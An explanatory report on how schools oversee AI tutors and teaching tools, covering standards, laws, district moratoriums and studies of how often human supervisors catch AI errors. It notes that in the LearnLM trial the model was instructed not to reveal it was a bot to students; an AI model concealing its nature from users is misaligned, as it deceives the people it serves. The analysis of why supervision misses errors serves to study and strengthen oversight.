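Some official reviews of AI tools leave out the answers the tools give. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, every tool must pass a data privacy and security review before students can use it. The review doesn't yet cover algorithmic bias or whether the tool teaches well, though the district plans to add both. A teacher could easily assume that an approved tool's answers have been checked too.

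Suppliers could also disclose each tool's knowledge cutoff and whether it searches the web. A teacher who knows that an AI tutor's knowledge ends in January can avoid using it for lessons on this autumn's elections. The stated date wouldn't show whether the tool's knowledge effectively ends earlier, though. England's standards ask suppliers to state a product's purpose and give the learners' age and the subject as examples of what to include, so a cutoff date would be easy to add.

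A school can also restrict a tool to certain subjects, as South Korea's government did before it launched AI textbooks in 2025. It held back the books for Korean and home economics and delayed those for social studies and science until 2027, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). The government was responding to feedback rather than outdated facts, but a school worried about such facts could similarly allow a chatbot in algebra and not in civics.

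Age limits are the most common restriction, and AI companies set some of them. In August 2025, OpenAI barred children under 13 from ChatGPT and required parental permission for older teenagers, while Anthropic required Claude's users to be adults, according to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025). These limits keep wrong answers from the children least able to judge them but don't make the answers more accurate.

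### While students are using it

In the strictest arrangement, a human tutor reads each draft reply and sends it, edits it or writes a new one. Google and Eedi used this method in their tutoring trial. It is the most reliable arrangement for stopping a wrong answer before the student sees it. A maths tutor would probably catch bad reasoning, but would have to look up a source or the number of moons a planet has, and could easily miss biased praise.

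Having a teacher approve every AI reply takes far more staff than most classrooms have. If 30 students each send ten messages in a 45-minute lesson, a teacher who does nothing else has nine seconds to read and approve each reply. Message approval therefore suits an online tutoring service with paid tutors better than a class with one teacher.

Under England's standards, teachers approve the type of help students get rather than each reply. Products should start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a real attempt. Switching to a mode that gives full answers more readily should require a teacher's permission or involve some other obstacle. These rules keep students making the effort that builds knowledge, but hints can be as wrong as full solutions.

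The same standards describe in detail what a dashboard might show. Products should save every prompt and response, and alert a supervisor when a student looks for harmful content or discloses something that suggests they are at risk. Teachers should also get reports on how long each student uses the tool and how often students ask it to do their thinking for them. An outdated answer, such as that Saturn has 146 moons, would not trigger any of these alerts.

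A teacher can also supervise in person. In New York City's high school pilots, students may use AI only "under the direct supervision of a trained educator", according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It is unclear how much such a teacher would see. According to the district's policy page, the tools let a teacher work with one small group while other students get help from the AI, but a teacher busy with that group can't also read the other students' screens.

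### After the answer

A teacher can review a sample of saved conversations, which takes less time than checking every reply. If a school's students get 3,000 replies a week and 7% are wrong, a teacher who reads 50 replies would find three or four errors and leave about 200 errors unread.

Sampling works better when errors cluster. In the Munich statistics exam, two questions accounted for more than a third of the faulty comments. A reviewer who spotted them could have rewritten the model's instructions for those questions before the next exam.

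Reviewers can also find bias in saved conversations by comparing the comments that hundreds of girls and boys received. But they then need to know each student's gender, and perhaps race or family income. This conflicts with another aim of England's standards, which is to store as little personal information as possible. An audit before purchase avoids the conflict because it can use invented students.

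Students and teachers can also report errors. England's standards call for a formal complaints procedure, though it is for safety problems. Reports can only cover errors that somebody noticed, and the learners in Li's statistics lesson reported few errors even when paid to. A correction also has to reach the students who saw the original answer. Saved conversations make this possible by showing who those students are.

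### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed legal rules on human oversight, but they don't cover most AI tutoring. The strict requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which in education are those used to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, choose their level of education or watch for cheating in exams. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

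| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A system that proposes grades for tests that count towards a final mark | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses |
| A placement tool that recommends a beginner or advanced class | A language app that students choose to use and that leads to no certificate |
| A learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide final grades | A learning companion that adapts lessons for students with dyslexia or ADHD |
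| Software that looks for cheating during an exam | A plagiarism checker for homework |

A tutor that only explains belongs in the right-hand column, but a very similar product belongs in the left if its maker intends teachers to use its reports in grading. The boundary is not fully settled, because the Act also covers evaluations used "to steer the learning process", which could describe a tutor that picks the next exercise based on a student's last result. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to clarify such cases.

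Some systems with a listed purpose are exempt from the requirements because they play only a small part in the decision. The Commission's examples include software that averages marks a teacher has already given.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A school would therefore not comply if it assigned oversight to a teacher who couldn't overrule the system.

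None of these requirements applies to education yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in some cases, which may ease the privacy problem for audits.

### England's product standards

England's Department for Education first published standards for AI tools in education in January 2025 and added sections on students' cognitive and emotional development a year later. The examples given for the monitoring rules include personal tutors and chatbots but not automated marking. The rules on privacy, security and testing apply more widely, to tools for teachers as well as students.

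Two of the standards address over-trust directly. Products should not show "absolute, or unjustified confidence" or flatter users, and they should avoid phrases like "I think", which could suggest that a person wrote the text. These rules are consistent with the experiments in which confident or friendly wording made people accept more wrong answers. But a tool can only avoid unjustified confidence if it can detect when an answer is doubtful, which remains difficult for outdated facts.

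The standards are guidance, written mainly for companies that sell to schools. A school can refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet them, but the standards have much less effect on a general chatbot that a student uses at home.

### Guidance elsewhere

UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education proposed a minimum age of 13 for using it in the classroom. In 2025, China's Ministry of Education issued guidelines that bar primary school pupils from using open-ended AI tools on their own. Because both limits are based on the student's age, they apply even to an AI tutor that only explains material and doesn't affect grades.

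US federal policy mostly encourages schools to use AI. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for AI throughout school education, including teacher training (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). That July, the US Department of Education issued a letter that allowed schools to spend federal money on AI tutoring, and it asked that educators lead the use of these tools. But in May 2026 the Surgeon General's office recommended that schools limit screen time.

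States have set firmer rules. Thirty-seven have published guidance on AI in schools, according to Gecker and Bynum. Utah has banned schools from using AI to grade student work or make high-stakes decisions about learning, and its districts must have AI policies by July 2027. News From The States reports that Ohio gave its districts until 1 July to adopt a policy, and that an Idaho law requires that no AI "replaces or eliminates a human teacher". That provision doesn't require the teacher to read what the AI tells students.

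Utah's ban and the EU's high-risk list both focus on decisions about students. This is reasonable, since an unfair grade can affect university admission and the student may have no way to challenge it. But the outdated facts and false explanations covered so far mostly reach students through tutoring, search and lesson plans, where the legal duties are much lighter.

### What most American schools have

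Many US schools have no formal rules on AI. *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (Ipsos, 2026) reports a poll of 545 teachers, conducted for the public radio network NPR in April and May and published in June. Only 33% said their school had a formal policy on student use of AI, and 23% said it had one on teacher use. Just over half (52%) said their school had given no guidance or that they weren't sure what the guidance was.

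Schools can lack guidance on AI without opposing it. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 39% of teachers said their school encouraged them to use AI in the classroom, while 7% said it discouraged them. Only 44% said their school provided any training.

Only 21% said their school provided AI software for students. This limits the usefulness of dashboards and saved conversations, because a school can usually monitor only the tools it supplies. Most American students use AI for homework, and much of that use must be on products teachers can't monitor.

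In the NPR poll, 39% of teachers said they now required more work in class because of AI, and the same share said they required more work by hand. These changes are a simpler form of oversight that lets teachers see what students can do without a chatbot, though they don't correct the chatbot's errors.

The poll also suggests that bans on AI grading affect a fairly small group of teachers. About 9% of all teachers had used AI for grading or written feedback (15% of those who had used AI for their work), while about a third had used it to plan lessons (52% of the same users). New York City bars AI from grading, placement and promotion but allows it for lesson planning, where the teacher alone is responsible for accuracy. Catching omissions like those in the Massachusetts lesson plans would therefore depend on each teacher.

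### New York City and Los Angeles

The strictest form of oversight is to withhold the tools. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for nearly 600,000 students, from its programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade. On the same day, Los Angeles officials disclosed a moratorium for all grades. It covers about 378,000 students but applies only to devices the district owns, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

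New York's high schools keep limited access to AI. Up to 50,000 students can take part in five pilot programmes, in no more than five classes per school. Students can use one of the tools, a maths coach called Edia, only in class and for up to 20 minutes a week. The district will switch off the generative features of about 38 other products on school devices, or drop a product if it can't disable those features separately. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need. Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, are banned in every grade.

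The New York district's stated reason for excluding younger children is that AI can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning, a concern that would remain even if AI tutors were perfectly accurate. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that "children need teachers and human connection in order to learn and grow", and spoke of protecting students' data from for-profit companies. The district's policy page also mentions that generative AI can produce inaccurate or biased information, but this was not the main reason for the decision.

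The reasons for the Los Angeles moratorium are harder to identify because senior administrators acted without a vote on AI. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that they were following the spirit of a school board decision in June to limit screen time. Board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting. According to LAist, the previous policy had allowed students aged 13 and over to use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. The moratorium therefore replaced human oversight with a ban. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay while the district reviewed how to use AI in teaching and what safeguards it needed.

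The two largest school districts in the US have banned AI in classrooms but still let teachers use it. Other districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also introduced bans, according to Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026).

A ban could in principle stop all four kinds of error on a school's devices, but it is hard to apply even there. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, notes that Google now puts an AI summary above its search results by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summary, but students can't forget what they have already read. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that generative AI is now part of so many products that schools will find it hard to separate out.

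The ban has even less effect at home. Los Angeles has no policy yet on what students do with their own devices, though it can track their activity when they log in with a school account. The same twelve-year-old can still ask a chatbot about Saturn's moons in the evening, with no teacher there to question the answer.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

Errors were only part of the reason South Korea's national AI textbook programme failed. The country introduced the textbooks in March 2025 at a public cost of more than 1.2 trillion won (about £650 million), according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. The government had meant them to be mandatory but made them optional within four months.

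On 4 August, South Korea's National Assembly passed a bill that removed AI textbooks' status as official textbooks. AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* explains that the bill limited the legal definition to printed books and e-books. Schools can still use AI textbooks as supplementary materials. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*, individual principals now decide whether to use them and must also find the money.

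Scroll.in reports that students, teachers and parents complained about factual errors, privacy risks, more screen time and heavier workloads. One student described classes delayed by technical faults and lessons that didn't match the student's level. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that parents and teachers were concerned about screen time, privacy and dependence on devices, but doesn't mention errors. Neither account gives an error rate, so we can't tell from them whether the AI books were less accurate than printed ones.

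Politics probably mattered more. The textbooks were a flagship project of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who lost office after parliament impeached him. His successor was sceptical of them, and the new ruling party passed the bill without opposition support. The case is therefore weak evidence that errors alone would turn a country against AI in schools, but it shows that official approval and a three-year, $760 million budget for teacher training didn't prevent complaints about accuracy.

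The new law also changed who does the vetting. A principal choosing supplementary software has far fewer staff to test it than a national ministry does, but can drop a bad product much more quickly.

### Should a teacher always be there?

Some people want a teacher's judgement at every stage. Tanishia Lavette Williams, a former teacher and principal, argues in The Hechinger Report that whoever plans a lesson must look for missing voices and adapt the material to the students in the room. Williams expects AI tools to repeat the omissions in their training data. New York's pilots apply a similar view to students' own use of AI by having an educator supervise every session.

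Others worry about students who have no teacher available. In a 45-minute lesson with 30 students, a teacher can give each student at most a minute and a half of individual attention on average. Menard (2026), in *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*, describes a teacher helping one student read a budget while a dozen others are ready for a follow-up question. A well-designed AI exercise could keep them working. Menard, whose organisation promotes AI in civic education, still wants the teacher to choose the sources and lead the discussion.

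Requiring a teacher to be present would also prevent students from using AI tools for homework, when they are least likely to have anyone else to ask. Students whose parents can neither help with algebra nor pay for a tutor could lose the only help available in the evening, while those with either kind of support would lose little.

Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, made a related argument about New York's moratorium, telling Klein that children from richer families will learn to use AI anyway and that poor children "will be the ones who will suffer". His argument is more about learning to use AI than getting help with schoolwork, but it has some support: RAND found that higher-income parents encourage their teenagers to use AI more. The argument is weaker for seven-year-olds, because they have years left to learn.

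Supporters of keeping AI from young pupils respond that nobody has shown its help is worthwhile. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that AI's effects on students are largely untested and that schools are "not even close" to having safe products. Jones would rather let schools or communities decide than have a single rule for a huge district. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, argues that bans push companies to remove the worst features. Clancy thinks New York's policy is too weak and objects that its high schoolers will be "guinea pigs for big tech".

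The disagreement depends partly on what students would do without the tool. If a teacher would help them instead, they lose little when supervision is required. If they would otherwise use an unmonitored chatbot on their phones, the requirement could leave them with worse answers and less oversight. If they would work the problem out themselves, they may be better off without the tool, even if it is accurate. All three happen in any large school, which is a reason to prefer different rules for different ages and tasks over a single rule.

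Message approval makes the most sense for young children and for tutoring services that can staff it. For older students doing homework, audits before purchase and regular reviews of saved conversations seem more practical, since they don't require a teacher to be available whenever a student asks a question.

A coalition of students, parents, educators and others will assess New York's moratorium and pilots, and is due to make recommendations in April 2027. The pilots are unlikely to show how much supervision helps, because every pilot class must have a supervising teacher, which leaves no unsupervised pilot classes for comparison.

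## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

Human supervisors catch some of an AI tool's errors, mainly those they can check against something in front of them, such as the question or the answer key. Nobody knows how many they miss. The most complete classroom trial of supervised AI tutoring checked for errors only in messages its supervisors had already changed.

### A tutor behind every message

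Google and the maths platform Eedi ran that trial in five UK secondary schools from 13 May to 30 June 2025 and described it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025). They tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, answered multiple-choice questions on Eedi in their normal maths lessons and got help when they made a mistake.

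Ninety-one of the students got a hint that Eedi's staff had written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 got a chat session. For each session, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for the tutor to check. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. They could approve, edit or replace each draft, and had to revise it until they would be happy to send it as their own. Students saw the same screen either way, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot.

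The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji, raises the figure to 76.4%. The next table gives the learning results, adjusted for how well students had done before the trial.

| What students got right after the help | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
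| Any remaining question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because it shows whether the help carried over to something new. LearnLM led human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may be equally good. Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at getting students to correct the original mistake.

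The trial is good evidence that a supervised AI tutor can match a human one in school maths. It can't show how much the supervision helped, because no student used LearnLM without a supervisor. Judging by their edits, the tutors seem to have mostly improved the teaching. They changed the pace in 44.3% of edits, often to let a student who had found the answer move on. They clarified the facts or the context in 33.6% and changed the tone in 19.5%.

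### Where the audit looked

After the trial, tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten and found five with factual errors, all of which they had corrected before students saw them. The trial's error rate of 0.1% is those five drafts out of all 3,617. But the review left out the 2,691 drafts the tutors had approved unchanged, where any errors they missed would be.

The 0.1% error rate is therefore a minimum. If the tutors caught half of LearnLM's errors, it made ten and students saw the other five. The learners in Li's statistics lesson reported only 15% of errors. If the tutors did no better, LearnLM made about 33 errors and its true error rate was 0.9%. Qualified maths teachers checking school maths surely did better than beginners, so the true rate is probably much closer to 0.1%.

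The five errors were also easy to check. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and another contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle". The other three misstated a detail of the exercise or the student's answer. In one, LearnLM wrote that a student had chosen "Certain" when the answer was "Impossible". A tutor could spot these by looking at the conversation. LearnLM also had fewer chances to make mistakes than an ordinary chatbot, because the platform gave it the correct answer and an explanation of the student's likely misconception.

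The trial provides no evidence about outdated answers, because mathematical facts such as the highest common factor of 6 and 9 don't change. The LearnLM team warns that the results are limited evidence even of how well the model would perform in history or literature.

It shows very little about bias either. The platform gave LearnLM each student's first name and predicted score, and told it to use "brief, simple language" for students predicted to score below 50%, which may be sensible teaching. The audit checked one message at a time for harmful or false content, so it could not have shown whether LearnLM also explained less to a student named Aisha than to one named Emily. That would require comparing the messages each student received.

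### How carefully do teachers check?

Teachers approve a similar share of AI drafts in ordinary use. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied 117 teachers on Tutoria, a platform that drafts comments on students' short answers. The teachers sent 77.8% of 1,349 drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited a draft.

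The approval rate could reflect good drafts or careless checking, and Borchers and colleagues didn't assess whether the drafts were correct. Many of the teachers also saw only a few drafts. If 22% of drafts need a change, a careful teacher who reads three has a 47% chance of finding nothing to edit. When teachers edited drafts, they cut the average comment from 48 words to 41, often replacing an explanation with a plain correction.

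In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias more directly. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning sincere, specific and about effort rather than talent. GPT-4 gave a verdict on most of the items, and the researchers arranged for 20% of its verdicts to be wrong.

On the items the AI got wrong, tutors made the wrong judgement 52% of the time when they saw no verdict, 66% when they saw the AI's verdict, and 75% when they also saw its written explanation. The explanations were meant to help people judge the AI's output, but they made its mistakes more persuasive and took longer to read.

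The tutors were also too sceptical at times. Judging by the published averages, they followed about 79% of the AI's right verdicts and 66% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.4. Their overall accuracy rose only from 69.6% without a verdict to 70.3% with one. The AI's verdicts were right 80% of the time, so the tutors would have been more accurate if they had accepted them all.

Whether praise is effective is partly a matter of opinion, and the tutors were 22 on average, so experienced teachers checking facts might do better. The evidence on checking facts is older and more limited, but it isn't encouraging. Kwon and Ko (2024) read the conversations of 22 secondary maths teachers using ChatGPT to write test questions on probability and statistics. Only one teacher identified mathematical errors in its responses. *ChatGPT as a tool for posing of mathematical problems by prospective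 teachers* also reports that trainees had difficulty finding ChatGPT's errors.

Another experiment, *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), had a more hopeful result. Each of 273 trainee teachers received one feedback message on a learning goal they had to revise. They were poor at guessing whether an expert, a fellow trainee or an AI had written it, and their guesses were related to the message's length rather than its quality. They rated AI feedback more highly when they thought a person had written it. But the better the feedback was, the more of it they used in their revisions, whoever they thought had written it. People may therefore use advice more sensibly than their opinions of it suggest.

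### Seven teachers and 143 word problems

Teachers seem to check best when they have knowledge that the model lacks. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven American maths teachers used ChatGPT to rewrite problems from their seventh-grade curriculum around their students' interests. They used 558 prompts to produce 143 problems, while researchers recorded them and asked about their reasons.

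Many of the teachers' corrections were about realism. One teacher pointed out that nobody can have half a coin. After ChatGPT turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, another asked for the driver to obey the speed limit. A third replaced the curtain rods in a shopping problem with something a twelve-year-old might buy. Fewer than ten of the 415 follow-up prompts dealt with inappropriate or biased content. In one case, ChatGPT had changed a boy and a girl in the original problem into two boys.

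Students found much less to correct. When the researchers asked them whether a problem contained any mistakes about the subject it used, only 18 of 446 responses named a specific one. The teachers had already fixed the worst mistakes, so this doesn't prove that students are worse at checking.

Walkington and colleagues conclude that putting a teacher in the loop doesn't guarantee that the teacher will monitor the AI, or that the monitoring will work. They suggest that teachers may be less critical on topics they know little about, such as video games, and may assume that the AI knows more. The study didn't count the errors that teachers missed. The teachers had also received two hours of training and knew that researchers were watching, so they probably checked more carefully than usual.

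It was also slow, taking about four minutes per problem, or 40 minutes for one new version of a ten-question assignment. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem but gave up on that once the sessions began. Walkington says in EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* that the effort hasn't shrunk in three years, even with training.

### When teachers get an AI assistant

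In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report a randomised trial in Turkey that tested what happens when nobody monitors how teachers use AI output. They gave some teachers in a chain of private schools a ChatGPT-based assistant matched to the national curriculum, while the others taught as usual. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students over ten weeks in spring 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). Teachers mostly used the tool to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

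Students whose teachers had the AI assistant found their classes less enjoyable, interesting and important. The drop in motivation was small, at 0.11 standard deviations. If motivation follows a bell curve, a random student from the ordinary classes would be more motivated than a random student from the AI classes about 53% of the time. Average exam results didn't change, but results and confidence both fell among students of teachers whose classes had done worse before the trial.

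Every teacher in this trial could correct or discard anything the tool wrote. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated its output as a first draft, while weaker ones used it unchanged. If that is right, supervision is weakest in the classrooms that most need it.

The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers neither visited classrooms nor examined the AI-written materials. The materials may have been accurate but dull. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial compared one assistant with whatever teachers chose. The trial shows that a teacher's involvement doesn't ensure good results, but it isn't evidence that errors reached students.

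### The workload of one lesson

Even a skilled and willing teacher has limited time. If 30 students each get 20 replies from an AI tutor in a 45-minute lesson, a teacher who reads all 600 replies before students see them has 4.5 seconds for each and no time for anything else.

The LearnLM team's informal simulation after the trial gives a rough idea of a realistic reviewing pace. Tutors managed 3.5 chats at once when supervising LearnLM, compared with 2.3 when writing the messages themselves, or about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35. With about eight turns in a session, a supervisor handles roughly 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. At that pace, one supervisor would need 1 hour and 49 minutes to check 600 replies, so the lesson would need three supervisors.

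A random 5% of the replies is only 30, which a teacher can read in five or six minutes. The next table compares how many errors there are to find at the LearnLM trial's error rate of 0.1% and at the Munich statistics exam's 7%.

| | Tool wrong 0.1% of the time | Tool wrong 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 600 replies | 0.6 | 42 |
| Errors in the 30 sampled replies | 0.03 | 2.1 |
| Chance that the sample contains an error | 3% | 89% |
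| Errors in the 570 unread replies | 0.57 | 39.9 |
| Replies to read for each error | 1,000 | 14 |

Sampling is almost useless for protecting the students in that lesson, because 95% of the errors are in replies that nobody reads. It is much better for judging the tool. After ten lessons, the teacher will have read 300 replies, and at the higher rate about 21 will be wrong. That is enough to estimate the tool's error rate at between 4% and 10% and to justify replacing it.

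Reviewing every answer makes little sense at the lower error rate, because a supervisor would read for about three hours to find one error. At the higher rate she would find one every two or three minutes, but the school would do better to stop using the tool than to hire three people to correct it. These figures also assume that the supervisor recognises every error she reads.

### Why rare errors slip through

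People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, partly because they get bored. But even a checker who never gets bored should become less suspicious as a tool improves.

Suppose a teacher feels some degree of doubt about every reply, usually more about wrong ones. She must decide how much doubt justifies stopping to look something up. Let p be the share of replies that are wrong, F the cost of a needless check and M the cost of a missed error. Her best policy is to check a reply when her level of doubt is more than

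((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)

times as common among wrong replies as among right ones.

If missing an error is ten times as bad as making a needless check, this threshold is about 1.3 when the tool is wrong 7% of the time and about 100 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. With the more accurate tool, nearly all her doubts are false alarms, so she is right to ignore all but the strongest.

If her doubts follow the usual bell curves, a teacher with a d′ of 2, slightly below that of the Duke engineering students, would catch 80% of the errors at the higher rate but only 10% at the lower one, even though she is equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones at both rates.

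Students are still better off with the more accurate tool. In the lesson of 600 replies, she misses about eight errors from the worse tool and about half an error from the better one. But her supervision does almost nothing to improve the better tool's results, and her approval is weak evidence that a particular reply is right.

Real supervisors also come to like an AI tool that works. One LearnLM tutor said they were disappointed by sessions without AI suggestions, and the tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. Nobody measured whether the tutors read the AI's drafts less carefully as a result.

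Airport security services deal with the same problem by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans. A tutoring service could similarly add known errors to the drafts its supervisors check, then remove any they miss before the drafts reach students. This would keep errors common enough to be worth looking for. It would also measure the share of errors that supervisors miss, which the LearnLM trial couldn't do.

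### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies algorithmic fairness, makes a more general case against relying on supervisors in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Governments often let an algorithm influence decisions about people on condition that an official oversees it. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, partly because automation bias persists after training. He also argues that because the policies are based on the assumption that oversight works, they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm.

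Lack of time adds to the first problem. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Hindi (2025) reports Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

People sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green discusses a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect used a computer-generated risk score. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, the staff were less likely to follow them. They had other information about each family and could see when a score didn't fit.

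Teachers can catch some errors because they have something to check the AI's text against. The tutors supervising LearnLM could see the question and the student's answer, and the teachers in Walkington's study knew what twelve-year-olds buy. Teachers are much less able to catch errors when they have only the AI's text. A history teacher who reads a smooth paragraph on a topic she hasn't studied can't check it unless she finds another source.

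Defenders of oversight can also argue that better-designed policies would work. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back the AI's verdict until the person has reached their own, so that it can't influence them. In Tutoria, teachers similarly mark an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI drafts a comment. This should protect the mark from automation bias, though not the comment. It also takes away much of the time saved, because the teacher has to read and judge every answer first. That is reasonable for grades, but it can't work for an AI tutor that replies to 30 students at once.

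Whether imperfect oversight is better than none depends on what students do when they know that somebody is checking. Suppose students working alone catch 15% of a tool's errors and accept the other 85%. If the school tells them that a teacher checks the answers, they may stop checking. They would still be better off with a teacher who reads every answer and catches half the errors, since only 50% would get through. But if the teacher reads only 5% of the answers, 95% of the errors would get through even if the teacher catches every error in the answers they read, which is worse than having no teacher check.

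The size of this effect in schools is unknown, because no study seems to have compared how much students check AI answers with and without a teacher's approval. But the calculation shows how Green's second flaw could harm students directly. A label such as "teacher-supervised" is useful if teachers really check the answers, but harmful if it mostly reassures people.

Responsibility can also shift to the supervisor. In the LearnLM trial, tutors took "ultimate responsibility" for every message, which was fair because they were paid experts who could replace any draft. Holding a teacher with 4.5 seconds per reply to the same standard would be much less fair, and it would give the company less reason to fix the tool.

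Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that any human oversight it proposes works, and let the public review the evidence. A school district could test its teachers' oversight by running a pilot with planted errors and publishing the share that teachers caught. This is a demanding standard for a vocabulary app, and small districts couldn't meet it alone. But it would stop districts from counting teachers as a safeguard without evidence that they catch errors.

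### Who is best placed to catch each kind of error?

A teacher can recognise an outdated fact when her own knowledge of it is newer than the tool's. This is likely for facts she uses every year or follows in the news. A civics teacher, for example, will probably know who won last month's election. A teacher is unlikely to have newer knowledge of a number such as Saturn's moon count, which she may have learned once and had no reason to look up since.

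Teachers often rely on a textbook to settle such questions. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher described generating a twelve-question test in which only three or four questions matched the textbook. A vice-principal restricted teachers' use of ChatGPT after one of its answers contradicted the prescribed book. Another teacher warned that AI can present wrong content in a polished structure, and that a colleague without a grounding in the subject would pass it on.

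Checking AI answers against the textbook is a good way to catch fabrications and material outside the syllabus. For facts that change, it only shows whether the answer matches what was accepted when the book was printed. To catch outdated answers, a teacher needs to suspect that a fact might have changed and check it against a recent source. A list of the changeable facts in each unit, which a department could update every summer, would probably help more than a general instruction to check everything.

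Bias is harder to catch, because supervisors see replies one at a time and a single reply usually looks reasonable. Many teachers may also share the bias. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers held back criticism from minority students and expected less of students with learning disabilities and those learning English. A teacher with the same habits will see warm but empty praise from an AI as good practice.

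Comparison makes bias visible. The teacher could see that the boy and girl had become two boys by checking the new problem against the original. An outside audit creates such comparisons on purpose by putting many labels on the same essay, which no classroom teacher has time to do.

A second AI model is better than a person at catching errors that are rare and easy to verify. It can recalculate every sum, look up every cited article and search for the latest figure without getting tired. It may also judge better than people in some areas. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 judged tutors' praise with up to 88% accuracy, well above that of tutors working alone.

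Suppose such a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct replies. If the tool is wrong 7% of the time, the teacher in the lesson of 600 replies would have about 49 flags to check, and 77% of them would be real errors. At the 0.1% error rate, she would have about 12 flags, nearly all false alarms. Checking those is still far less work than reading 600 replies, but she might soon learn to ignore the flags.

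*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course in which an AI marked scanned tests against a supplied solution and flagged low-confidence marks for the instructor to review. The AI does not flag a wrong mark if its confidence is high, so the instructor does not check it.

A second model is least useful for catching outdated facts and omissions, because it may share them with the first. The checker needs a good search tool or a current reference to catch outdated facts. Before anyone can spot omissions, somebody has to decide what the lesson should include, and a teacher who knows the subject is well placed to do that.
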